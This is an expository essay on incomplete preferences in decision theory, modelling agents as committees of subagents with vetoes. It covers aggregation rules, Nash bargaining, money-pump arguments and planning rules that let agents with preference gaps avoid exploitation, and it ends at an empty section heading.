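# Agents made of subagents: incomplete preferences and how such agents bargain

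## What are incomplete preferences, and what does a committee have to do with them?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose, given what it wants and believes. It usually models an agent with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The agent picks the option with the highest number, or the highest average when the result is uncertain. This works only if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it can rank every pair of outcomes as better, worse or equally good. If some pairs are unranked, its preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function describes it. One alternative is to describe such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, together with a rule that turns their views into one choice. The subagents may be people who share a household or a firm, or parts of a single mind.

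*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives the example of a committee with a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Any change to the pizza needs the consent of both. The committee would accept pepperoni in place of plain cheese, since one member gains and the other loses nothing. Both members would also accept a pizza with both toppings, whatever they have now. But if the committee has only pepperoni, the pepperoni member refuses a switch to only mushrooms, and if it has only mushrooms, the mushroom member refuses the opposite switch, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it has.

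This behaviour isn't obviously foolish, because no series of swaps that the committee accepts can leave either member worse off than at the start. Yet no utility function over pizzas fits it. If one pizza had a higher utility, the committee would give up the other to get it. If the utilities were equal, the committee would be willing to make a free swap in either direction. But it refuses to swap in either direction. Wentworth argues that for any preferences that don't run in a circle, some committee with vetoes can reproduce them.

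### The axiom that the committee breaks

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for a utility function to describe them. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities (a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome). An agent's preferences among lotteries fit the maximising of expected utility, the probability-weighted average, if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states them formally; in words they come to this:

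- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

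The pizza example contains no gambles, so only Completeness and Transitivity apply to it. Transitivity holds because if neither member loses by switching from one pizza to a second, or from the second to a third, then neither loses by switching directly from the first to the third. Completeness fails for exactly one pair of pizzas.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were themselves tentative about this axiom. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes them asking the reader to accept "for the moment" the picture of a person whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete". The picture's plausibility depends on the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) finds it fairly compelling for a set of investment portfolios, but much less so for a choice between making two more people literate and letting two more people reach the age of sixty.

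The pizza committee poses a problem for some economists' view that preferences are just records of choice. On that view, an agent's preferences are automatically complete because it has to choose something. But the committee's choices depend on what it already holds, so it picks pepperoni over mushrooms on one day and mushrooms over pepperoni on another. One could restore a consistent ranking by including the history in each option ("mushrooms, having given up pepperoni"), but that would no longer be a ranking of pizzas.

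According to the same encyclopedia entry, most decision theorists require something weaker than Completeness, namely that the missing comparisons can be filled in without breaking the other requirements of rationality. A completion is a complete ranking that keeps every preference the agent already has and fills in the gaps. The pizza committee has several. One scores cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushrooms 2 and both toppings 3, and another swaps the scores for pepperoni and mushrooms. Wentworth warns against treating one of these as the committee's real but hidden ranking, as if the missing preference were merely unknown. Between pepperoni and mushrooms, the committee is disposed to keep whichever it already has.

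### Gaps and ties

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, finding each at least as good as the other, or it may have a preferential gap, finding neither at least as good as the other. A single choice doesn't reveal which, because an agent that has to pick will pick something either way. Slightly improving one option can distinguish the two cases, because an indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, while an agent with a preferential gap may still prefer neither.

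Thornley applies the test to two pairs of options. The first is two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If an eleventh bill is added to one pot, the agent prefers that pot, so it was indifferent before. The second pair is a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the agent prefers neither. If a dollar is added to the egg, the agent may well still have no preference, in which case it was never indifferent. If the egg and the album had been equally good, the egg plus a dollar would be better than the album, because it is better than the egg alone.

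The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the same reasoning, as an argument about value, to the 1950s. It retells the philosopher Joseph Raz's case of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better does not seem to settle the choice. The main objection is that one career may be better, or the two may be equal, but it is vague which of these is true, or we don't know. This objection is serious for the choice of career, but it has less force against the pizza committee, where both members' tastes are definite and known and the swap still doesn't happen.

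A gap is more than a pair of options the agent has yet to think about. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the axioms by asking whether a trader could drain money from agents who break them. Gustafsson compares a complete agent to a calculator, which doesn't store the answer to every sum but can work it out on request. Completeness requires only that the agent have a procedure like this for comparing options. His definition of a gap also requires that some small changes to the options leave it open. If any small change could close a gap, it would make no practical difference whether an agent had gaps or ties.

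### Three rules for a committee

Whether a committee has gaps in its preferences depends on how it combines its members' utilities. Here u₁(x) is the utility the first member gets from option x, u₂(x) is the second member's, and so on. Three rules for combining utilities matter most.

- Veto rule: the committee leaves the status quo s for an option x only if x makes no member worse off, that is, uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every member i.
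- Weighted-sum rule: the committee picks the option with the highest w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + …, where the w's are fixed positive weights.
- Product rule: the committee picks the option with the highest (u₁(x) − z₁)^w₁ × (u₂(x) − z₂)^w₂ × …, where zᵢ is a zero point for member i, below which no member may fall.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes adding up utilities as the most widely accepted method across the social sciences, philosophy and AI development, and contrasts it with multiplying them, which it presents as the method of people who decide by agreement. Wentworth's committee uses the veto rule instead.

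Only the veto rule can leave two options unranked. The other two rules reduce each option to a single number, so one option always ranks higher or the two tie. To illustrate, suppose each member gets a utility of 0 from having no pizza, 1 from a pizza without their favourite topping, and 2 from one with it. All the weights are 1, and the zero point is having no pizza.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Sum | Product |
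|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mushrooms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mushrooms, extra cheese | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.31 |
| Both toppings | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Pepperoni and mushrooms tie under both the sum and the product. Adding extra cheese to the mushroom pizza, worth 0.1 to each member, breaks both ties. Under the veto rule, a committee that holds pepperoni still won't switch, because the member who prefers pepperoni would drop from 2 to 1.1.

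People who accept gaps in preferences typically think that a large enough improvement often settles the choice, as *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) observes. In a committee, whether it does depends on which members value the improvement. A side dish worth 1 to the pepperoni member brings that member back up to 2, which removes the objection. No amount of extra mushrooms would remove it, because that member gets nothing from them.

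The weights in the sum express how much each member counts and also convert one member's units into another's. The conversion is needed because a utility function records only how one agent's options compare with each other. If someone is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on that person's scale. This doesn't determine how long the scale is relative to anyone else's. Multiplying all the pepperoni member's utilities by ten makes the sum favour pepperoni, 21 to 12, though neither member's tastes have changed. The product rule avoids this problem because the same change multiplies every option's product by the same factor. However, it requires a zero point, and the choice of zero point can matter a great deal. If utilities are measured from plain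 cheese, pepperoni alone gives 1 × 0 = 0, which is no better than plain cheese.

### Bargaining with an outsider

A committee may also have to bargain with an outsider when each needs the other's consent. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) is the usual starting point for such problems. It analyzes what two people should each expect to get when there is more than one way they could both gain by cooperating.

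Suppose two parties can divide a pound between them, and each values every penny of its own share equally. If they make no deal, the first party gets 0.3 of a pound from elsewhere and the second gets 0.1. These two amounts are the disagreement point. The bargaining zone is the set of deals that both parties prefer to the disagreement point, which here means every split that gives the first party more than 0.3 and less than 0.9. Nash's solution is the deal in this zone that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the first party's share is x, that product is (x − 0.3)(0.9 − x), which is highest at x = 0.6. Each party then gains 0.3, and the product is 0.09. An even split would give gains of 0.2 and 0.4, and a product of 0.08. The party with the better fallback therefore gets more of the pound, although both gain equally. If both fallbacks were zero,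 each party would get half.

Nash derives the product from three conditions on the outcome. The bargainers don't settle on one deal when another would give both of them more. When the situation is symmetrical, they gain equally. If deals they would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same. Nash also assumes they can agree to gamble between deals, so any mixture of two available deals is also available.

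We can choose each bargainer's units so that the deal with the highest product gives both a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a deal into (1, 1) would push the product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical square whose outer edge has (1, 1) at its midpoint. If every deal in the square were available, the bargainers would choose (1, 1) under the first two conditions. They still choose it from the real set of deals, because narrowing the square to that set only removes deals they would not have chosen.

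Nash's solution is thus the product rule with equal weights and with the disagreement point as its zero point, and it can differ from the outcome with the largest total gain. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack, among other things, a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. The whole trade gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack 5. If Bill had kept the ball, the gains would have been 14 and 4, which is a larger total (18 instead of 17) but a smaller product (56 instead of 60).

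All of this requires a utility function for each bargainer. The first assumption Nash uses to construct one is Completeness, which means that a bargainer offered any two prospects can say which is preferable or that they are equally desirable. A committee that uses the weighted-sum rule meets that assumption and can bargain as if it were one person. A committee that uses the veto rule has no single gain to enter into the product. Each member has a separate disagreement utility, and a deal that gives any member less than that is outside the bargaining zone, however much the other members and the outsider would gain.

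## Why model an agent that cannot be exploited as a committee?

Several veto-holders are harder for an outsider to negotiate with than a single maximiser, so we should have a reason to describe an agent as a committee. Wentworth's reason starts from a familiar argument for utility functions, which *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates with sugar in coffee. Someone can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two lumps and three, and when cups taste the same they prefer less sugar. But they can tell one lump from three, and they prefer three. If they start with three lumps, they will pay a penny to swap to two, another penny to swap to one, and a third penny to go back to three. They end up with the same coffee they started with and three fewer pennies.

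Evolution and market competition tend to weed out agents that lose resources like this, so the survivors' preferences probably aren't circular. Wentworth thinks this lets us model the survivors as committees, but doesn't support the usual conclusion that they maximise a utility function. The pizza committee never loses resources this way, yet no utility function fits its preferences.

### From a graph to a committee

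*Why Subagents?* draws an agent's preferences as a graph in which a path of arrows leads from A to B if and only if the agent prefers B to A. In the pizza example, arrows run from plain cheese to pepperoni and to mushrooms, and from each of those to the pizza with both toppings. No path connects pepperoni and mushrooms.

If a graph has no circles, we can line up its options so that every arrow points forwards. Computer scientists call this topological sorting. We pick an option that no arrow points to, put it next in the line, delete it from the graph and repeat. (A finite graph without circles always has such an option, because otherwise we could walk backwards along the arrows until we visited some option twice, which would make a circle.) Each option's place in the line serves as its utility. Cheese comes first and both toppings last, with pepperoni and mushrooms between them in either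 order.

Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function, and economists call it a Richter-Peleg representation. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, define it as a function that gives two options the same number if the agent is indifferent between them, and gives the preferred option a higher number if the agent prefers one. They show that, for any countable set of options, such a function exists exactly when no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

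With uncountably many options, even complete preferences may have no such function. Suppose an agent cares about two goods, each in amounts from 0 to 1, and uses the second only to break ties in the first. For each amount of the first good, the function would have to give a higher number to having all of the second good than to having none of it. The intervals between these pairs of numbers can't overlap, so each contains a fraction that no other contains. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many amounts of the first good, so no such function exists.

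Even when a weak utility function exists, it doesn't show which options the agent leaves unranked. Gorno and Monteiro point out that two options with the same number may be either tied or unranked. In the pizza line, pepperoni and mushrooms are unranked, but the agent appears to prefer one to the other.

A committee does record the gaps. If x and y are unranked, no path leads from x to y, so we can add an arrow from y to x without creating a cycle. Sorting the enlarged graph then gives a complete ranking with x above y. Adding the opposite arrow instead gives a ranking with y above x. We construct both rankings for every gap and assign each ranking to its own member. All the members share the agent's preferences, because every ranking respects the original arrows, but for each gap at least one member vetoes the swap in each direction.

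This recipe uses two members per gap, which is often more than necessary. The minimum number of members needed is the graph's order dimension. The pizza graph has one gap and an order dimension of 2, since a single member would rank every pair, leaving no gap.

Adding olives to the menu, and a third member who wants only olives, gives a case that needs three members. Each member gets a utility of 1 from a pizza with their topping and 0 from one without it.

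| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Olive member |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁: pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂: mushrooms | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₃: olives | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b₁: mushrooms and olives | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b₂: pepperoni and olives | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b₃: pepperoni and mushrooms | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each b is better than every a with a different number. For example, pepperoni alone (a₁) is worse than b₂ and b₃, which both include pepperoni, but there is a gap between a₁ and b₁.

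No two members could reproduce these preferences. The committee refuses to swap a₁ for b₁, a₂ for b₂, or a₃ for b₃. With only two members, one of them would have to veto at least two of these swaps, say those from a₁ to b₁ and from a₂ to b₂. That member's utilities would satisfy u(a₁) > u(b₁) and u(a₂) > u(b₂). But the committee accepts b₁ in place of a₂ and b₂ in place of a₁, so u(b₁) ≥ u(a₂) and u(b₂) ≥ u(a₁). Together these give u(a₁) > u(b₁) ≥ u(a₂) > u(b₂) ≥ u(a₁), which is impossible. The same pattern with n toppings needs n members.

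Wentworth treats a path of arrows as a preference, and the committee model depends on this convention. Gorno and Monteiro give an example of an agent that prefers a to b and b to c but doesn't rank a against c. These preferences aren't circular, yet no committee with vetoes could have them, because if no member loses by moving from c to b or from b to a, then no member loses by moving from c to a. To fit the model, an agent must therefore also be willing to make directly any swap that it would make in stages. The money pump argument against circular preferences doesn't establish this.

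Wentworth notes that infinitely many options may require infinitely many members. Order dimension counts rankings, and not every ranking has a utility function. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022) explain in *On a geometrical notion of dimension for partially ordered sets* that the smallest number of utility functions needed to represent the preferences equals the order dimension when the options are countable, but can differ when they aren't. For example, preferences in which a second good only breaks ties in the first form a single ranking, so their order dimension is 1, but representing them takes uncountably many utility functions.

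### Path dependence and markets

Wentworth wants gaps in preferences mainly to handle path dependence, where an agent's preferences depend on how it got to where it is. His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are inconsistent as a ranking of cities. The inconsistency disappears if we treat New York reached from DC and New York reached from Philadelphia as two different states, and do the same for Boston. The route is then a hidden state, which affects the traveller's choice but can't be seen by an observer who sees only the current city. The traveller cannot switch directly from one version of New York to the other, and Wentworth treats the two as unranked.

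A market works similarly, with the distribution of wealth as its hidden state. Suppose a market has two traders, one who would give up to two pears for an apple and one who would give up to two apples for a pear. If the apple lover owns the whole stock, the market will trade a pear for an outsider's apple but refuse the reverse trade. If the pear lover owns the same stock, the market will do the opposite. No utility function over the market's total stock fits both cases. Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent.

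The market also has a preference gap between the two distributions of wealth, because neither trader will give the other everything for nothing. Under Wentworth's rule, such a market accepts an outside trade if the traders can share the results in a way that leaves none of them worse off. They may therefore have to agree on how to share the results before the market can accept the trade.

### Adding gambles

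The options so far have been certain outcomes rather than lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that dropping Completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but didn't develop the idea. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, was the first to work out such a theory, using a single function. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has a higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. This is Wentworth's weak utility function applied to lotteries, and it likewise doesn't show where preferences are missing. Aumann (1964), in a correction under the same title, reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated, but true under a stronger continuity assumption or when a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences.

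Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a whole set U of utility functions instead. The agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q if and only if

E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. This is unanimity among members who all maximise expected utility and agree on the odds. Adding up their utilities with positive weights gives one of Aumann's functions, since a preferred lottery is worse for no member and better for at least one. The weighted-sum rule therefore produces a completion of the veto committee's preferences.

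The theorem assumes Transitivity, Independence and a form of continuity. Continuity requires that if p stays at least as good as q while the odds in both lotteries gradually change, p is still at least as good as q when the odds reach their limits. The set of outcomes must also be a compact metric space, such as a finite list or all sums of money between zero and a fixed ceiling. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) drop this restriction in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. They find that when the space of gambles has countably many dimensions, Independence and a weaker continuity condition are enough for a set of utility functions to represent the preferences. When the space has uncountably many dimensions, some preferences meet both conditions but cannot be represented by any such set.

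Gambles tell us more about the members than sure things do. One pizza committee might have members who each care about a single topping. Another might have members who each have a complete ranking:

| Pizza | First committee's pepperoni member | First committee's mushroom member | Second committee's pepperoni fan | Second committee's mushroom fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
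| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushrooms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The two committees accept exactly the same swaps of one pizza for another. Now suppose each has a pepperoni pizza, and someone offers to replace it with a coin toss between a pizza with both toppings and one with only mushrooms. The first committee's pepperoni fan refuses because their expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.5. The second committee accepts because its pepperoni fan's expected utility stays at 2 and its mushroom fan's rises.

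Even preferences over gambles don't determine who is on the committee. According to Dubra and colleagues, two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same larger set when we add all positively weighted sums of their functions, all versions shifted by a constant, and the limits of these. We could add a member whose utility is twice the pepperoni member's plus three times the mushroom member's, and the committee's preferences would stay the same, because the new member never objects unless one of the others does. If a finite committee has no such redundant members, its preferences determine each member's utility function up to its unit and zero point, unless the members' interests are so opposed that some positively weighted sum of their utilities is the same for every outcome. The preferences never determine how one member's units compare with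 another's.

*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) extends the approach to cases where the odds are a matter of opinion. Each option gives a lottery over prizes in each possible state of the world, such as rain or sunshine. Nau assumes finitely many states and prizes, with a best prize and a worst one, and keeps the usual axioms except Completeness. The result is a set of functions that can assign the same prize different values in different states. To get a set of members who each have one probability distribution and one utility function, Nau has to strengthen the axiom that preferences among prizes are the same in every state. Even then, choices can't reveal what a member believes, because a member who thinks rain is likely may choose exactly like one who cares more about what happens when it rains.

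*Why Subagents?* leaves the case of uncertainty wide open. It conjectures that any agent that cannot be exploited, even a path-dependent one, can be represented as a committee whose members each have probabilities and utilities. The theorems above, most of which predate the conjecture, provide this committee, but only for agents with fixed preferences. They also assume their axioms instead of deriving them from the assumption that the agent cannot be exploited. That derivation is hard to supply. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

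Independence in particular is open to dispute when preferences have gaps. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes gets the Fabergé egg and which gets the wedding album, and someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, even with a dollar added to either. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* calls this kind of case opaque sweetening and argues that the agent should prefer the right-hand box. That box offers the same odds of egg and album plus a dollar, so Independence implies that the agent should prefer it, and a committee whose members all like money would choose it unanimously. But however the coin landed, the agent doesn't prefer what is in the right-hand box to what is in the left. An agent that is content with either box therefore never ends up with something it likes less than what it passed up,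 even though it isn't a committee of expected-utility maximisers.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* starts with agents that have gaps in their preferences, represents them with sets of utility functions, and proves that with a suitable planning rule they avoid sure losses even under uncertainty. So a committee can be safe from exploitation, but it doesn't follow that every agent safe from exploitation is a committee.

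### Does the agent have members?

Where these theorems apply, they show that an agent chooses as if it were a committee. This is a rather weak conclusion, because a set of utility functions, possibly an infinite one, can represent any transitive preferences over sure things. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) cites Evren and Ok for this representation result.

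To prove this, we appoint one member for each option z. That member gets 1 from every option the agent finds at least as good as z, and 0 from every other option. If the agent finds x at least as good as y, then every member who gets 1 from y also gets 1 from x, so nobody objects to a move from y to x. Otherwise, the member for y objects.

For the four pizzas, this gives a committee of four. One member is happy with anything, one wants pepperoni, one wants mushrooms, and one is happy only with both. This committee makes exactly the same swaps as the original committee of two, but it would be odd to conclude that the agent contains a part that is happy with anything. The choice between the two descriptions could still matter if the committee used the weighted-sum rule instead of vetoes, because the member who wants both toppings would then count as well.

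Gaps in preferences can also have explanations that don't involve committee members. Nau lists three reasons why Completeness may be inappropriate: an analyst may know only some of a person's preferences, the person may have limited powers of discrimination, or there may be several decision makers who disagree. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) adds uncertainty about one's own tastes. The same mathematics can describe all of these, but negotiation is possible only when there are several decision makers. In the market example, we know from the start that there are several traders, so we don't need a theorem to infer them.

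Describing an agent as a committee arguably has the same status as describing it with an ordinary utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility, not that it stores a number for every outcome. If an "as if" description is good enough for single maximisers, it should be good enough for committees. This seems right as long as we use the description only to predict which swaps an agent will accept. We can't use it to infer what members could do for one another. Real members might offer side payments or agree by contract to follow a single utility function, but an agent that merely chooses like a committee has no members to make such deals. Wentworth guesses, more boldly, that a full scan of a human brain would look more like several negotiating optimisers than like one, a claim that only evidence about brains and behaviour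 could support.

### Keeping what you have

A set of utility functions shows which options are unranked, but not what the agent will do when it has to choose between them. Wentworth further assumes that the committee keeps what it has. Dubra and colleagues likewise treat a bias towards the status quo as an optional addition to a model of incomplete preferences. Wentworth makes this assumption because path dependence requires it, as in a market that never redistributes its own wealth. The case for it is weaker when an agent has no hidden state like the market's distribution of wealth.

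Thornley's agent, unlike Wentworth's committee, may choose either option in a gap, as long as it never chooses something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it holds the egg and expects to be offered the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. It may accept the album, but it will then refuse the egg minus a dollar because it gave up the plain egg. Wentworth's committee would refuse the album. Neither loses a dollar, and both could have exactly the same preferences.

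*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* applies a similar idea to whole plans. The agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available one, and avoids plans that were worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. It can choose freely among the rest. The paper's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, so it picks one arbitrarily and walks towards it. A mule run by Wentworth's committee would instead stay put if standing still were its status quo and walking towards either one made some member worse off.

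This difference affects anyone who trades with such an agent. If a collector offers the album for the egg, Wentworth's committee will refuse, but Thornley's agent might accept even if the collector adds no money.

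## Will the members contract their way to a single utility function?

A committee that keeps what it has can miss out when offers come in a series. Suppose a committee of two holds option A, and its members value the options like this:

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (status quo) | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |

Someone offers to swap A for C and then C for B, but never A for B directly. Member 2 vetoes the move to C because it would lower its utility from 1 to 0. If the committee did get to C, member 1 would veto the move to B, which would lower its utility from 3 to 2. So the committee stays with A, even though both members prefer B.

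Wentworth and Lorell (2023) raise this kind of objection in *Why Not Subagents?*, where Wentworth revises his own earlier picture. They argue that a committee with gaps in its preferences follows dominated strategies, meaning it ends up with something it likes less than what another available strategy would have given it. The members therefore have a reason to agree in advance on how to treat the unranked pairs, and each such agreement brings the committee closer to a single utility function. Thornley notices the same weakness in Wentworth's rule of trading only for something better. An agent following this rule won't swap its option for one it doesn't rank against the original, even if it could then swap that for an improved version of the original.

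### A contract for two swaps

In the example, the members could sign a contract before the first swap. Member 2 agrees to C, and member 1 promises not to veto B if it is offered. Let q be the probability of that offer. The committee then gets B with probability q and C otherwise, so the contract is worth 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q to member 1 and 2q to member 2.

Member 1 gains whatever q is, since 3 − q is never less than 2. Member 2 gets 1 from the status quo, and so agrees only if q is at least 1/2. At q = 0.8 the contract is worth 2.2 to member 1 and 1.6 to member 2, and both sign. At q = 0.4 it is worth 2.6 to member 1 and 0.8 to member 2, and member 2 refuses unless member 1 can offer something else. A committee that added up the two utilities would take C even if B would never follow, because a total of 3 is more than 2. The members' contract doesn't always maximize the total, because each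 member has to gain from signing it.

Before the contract, the committee didn't rank C against A or B. Under the contract it trades A for C and C for B, like an agent that ranks B above C and C above A. If the contract covers every offer the committee will ever get, no one can tell from its behaviour that its preferences were ever incomplete.

Wentworth's later post *What's hard about the shutdown problem* gives a version that relies on chance. Suppose the committee prefers A₂ to A₁ and ranks neither against B. Without an agreement, it will get A₁ with probability 40%, A₂ with 10% and B with 50% (a commenter on the post supplies these figures). The members agree to turn A₁ into B in 30 cases out of 100, and B into A₂ in another 30. The committee then gets A₁ with probability 10%, A₂ with 40% and B still with 50%. Each member's expected utility changes by 0.3 × (u(A₂) − u(A₁)), because the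 gains and losses of B cancel out. No member finds A₂ worse than A₁, so no member is worse off in expectation.

It is less obvious that an agent without members should want this agreement. Whenever the agreement makes a difference, the agent gives up one option for another that it doesn't prefer. The choice between the two closed boxes with the egg and the album has the same structure. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Tomi Francis and Johan Gustafsson argue for the box with the added dollar from Transitivity, the sure-thing principle (roughly, if you would prefer a gamble whether or not some event happens, you should prefer it before you know), and the claim that it is appropriate to look only at the odds, at least when all the outcomes are comparable. If they are right, the agreement is an improvement even for an agent that has gaps in its preferences but no members.

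### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

*Money-Pump Arguments* tries to show that gaps can lead an agent to pay for nothing, as well as to miss gains. In the simplest attempt, which Thornley traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang, a trader offers the agent the album for its egg, then offers the egg back for the album plus a dollar. An agent with a gap may accept both offers and end up a dollar short, but it doesn't have to. It may keep the album, in which case the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg.

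Gustafsson therefore constructs a sequence in which the agent's preferences do seem to force it to pay. The agent can keep the egg for free by refusing all of these offers:

1. Pay a dollar and keep the egg, and the trader goes away.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg, and the trader goes away.
3. Take the album for the egg.
4. Take the album minus a dollar for the egg.

The agent gets each offer only if it has refused the earlier ones. We work backwards, assuming the agent follows a principle of precaution, under which it doesn't go on to a later choice that might leave it with something worse than it can have now and can't leave it with anything better. At the fourth offer the agent has no preference, so it might take the album minus a dollar. At the third, refusing could therefore leave it with the album minus a dollar and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album, so it takes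 the album. At the second, it has no preference between paying two dollars and going on to get the album, so it might pay. At the first, refusing could lose it two dollars and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the egg minus one dollar, so it pays the dollar.

Thornley's policy is never to choose something worse than an option already turned down. This stops the sequence at the fourth offer, because an agent that has refused the album won't take the album minus a dollar, so it keeps the egg. Refusing the third offer is then safe. An agent that has refused to pay one dollar also won't pay two, so refusing the first offer leads to the egg or the album without a loss. By Gustafsson's own principle of precaution, the agent should now refuse to pay.

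Thornley proves that such a policy never makes an agent choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, and it prefers Y to Z. The policy rules out Y only if Y is worse than X. But then Z is worse than X too, and an agent that looked ahead would have seen this and taken X. If the agent lacks the knowledge or the ability to reason backwards, we can blame any loss on that and not on the gaps in its preferences.

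The remaining dispute is whether an agent may take account of options it can no longer have. Gustafsson assumes it may not, so at the fourth offer the agent should treat the refused album as a sunk cost and consider only the remaining options. This has some appeal as a claim about rationality. But Thornley is asking what capable agents will actually do, and an agent that can avoid losses by remembering what it turned down has good reason to remember. I find Thornley's position stronger on that question, since remembering never requires the agent to choose something it likes less.

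This trader can't exploit the veto committee, which refuses every offer because each would leave some member worse off. The committee does have a problem with the swaps from A to C to B, which Thornley's policy doesn't solve by itself. When the first offer comes, the agent hasn't turned anything down yet, so the policy doesn't stop it from keeping A. It also needs a rule for choosing among whole plans.

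### Choosing a whole plan

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposes a planning rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, and any plan that is exactly as good as one it has ruled out. It also rules out plans that were worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage, which serves the same purpose as Thornley's policy. Comparing whole plans keeps the agent from missing gains.

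Petersen sets two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if, in addition, it never even permits itself a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The results depend on how far the agent plans:

| How the agent plans | When outcomes are certain | When they are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| One choice at a time | Unexploitable, but may still stumble into a loss | No result |
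| Picks a plan now and reconsiders it at each step | Opportunistic | Plans stay acceptable, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Predicts its later choices and works backwards | Opportunistic | Plans stay acceptable, even without that condition |

"Plans stay acceptable" means that a plan the agent approves of at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out, and that any plan it accepts later is one it would have approved of at the start. The agent therefore never abandons a good plan halfway and ends up with a course of action that was worse from the start. An agent that sticks to its original plan gets the same guarantee, though it may have to act against its preferences later.

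The agent that works backwards needs the rule to take the past into account. Petersen proves that otherwise such an agent can still pass up a sure gain, because it compares options locally and overlooks the alternatives elsewhere. The results don't require full Transitivity, only that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference. For the uncertain cases, Petersen also assumes that the agent has definite probabilities and that its preferences stay the same over time. In ethics, *Bracketing Cluelessness* similarly extends certain theories to sequences of choices to answer the charge that they recommend giving up value for nothing.

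So gaps need not make an agent behave foolishly. In the example, the plans lead to A, B or C. Under Petersen's rule, the agent strikes out A because B is better, and it may then pick either B or C. If it picks C, member 2 gets 0, which is less than the status quo. An agent without members has no reason to object, since it doesn't rank C below A, but members with vetoes would object. To follow the rule, they would have to give up their step-by-step vetoes, and member 2 would agree to that only if B were likely enough, so the members would first need a contract. Petersen refutes the claim that an agent must lose by having gaps, but not the claim that members with vetoes gain by contracting.

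### How far does planning fill the gaps?

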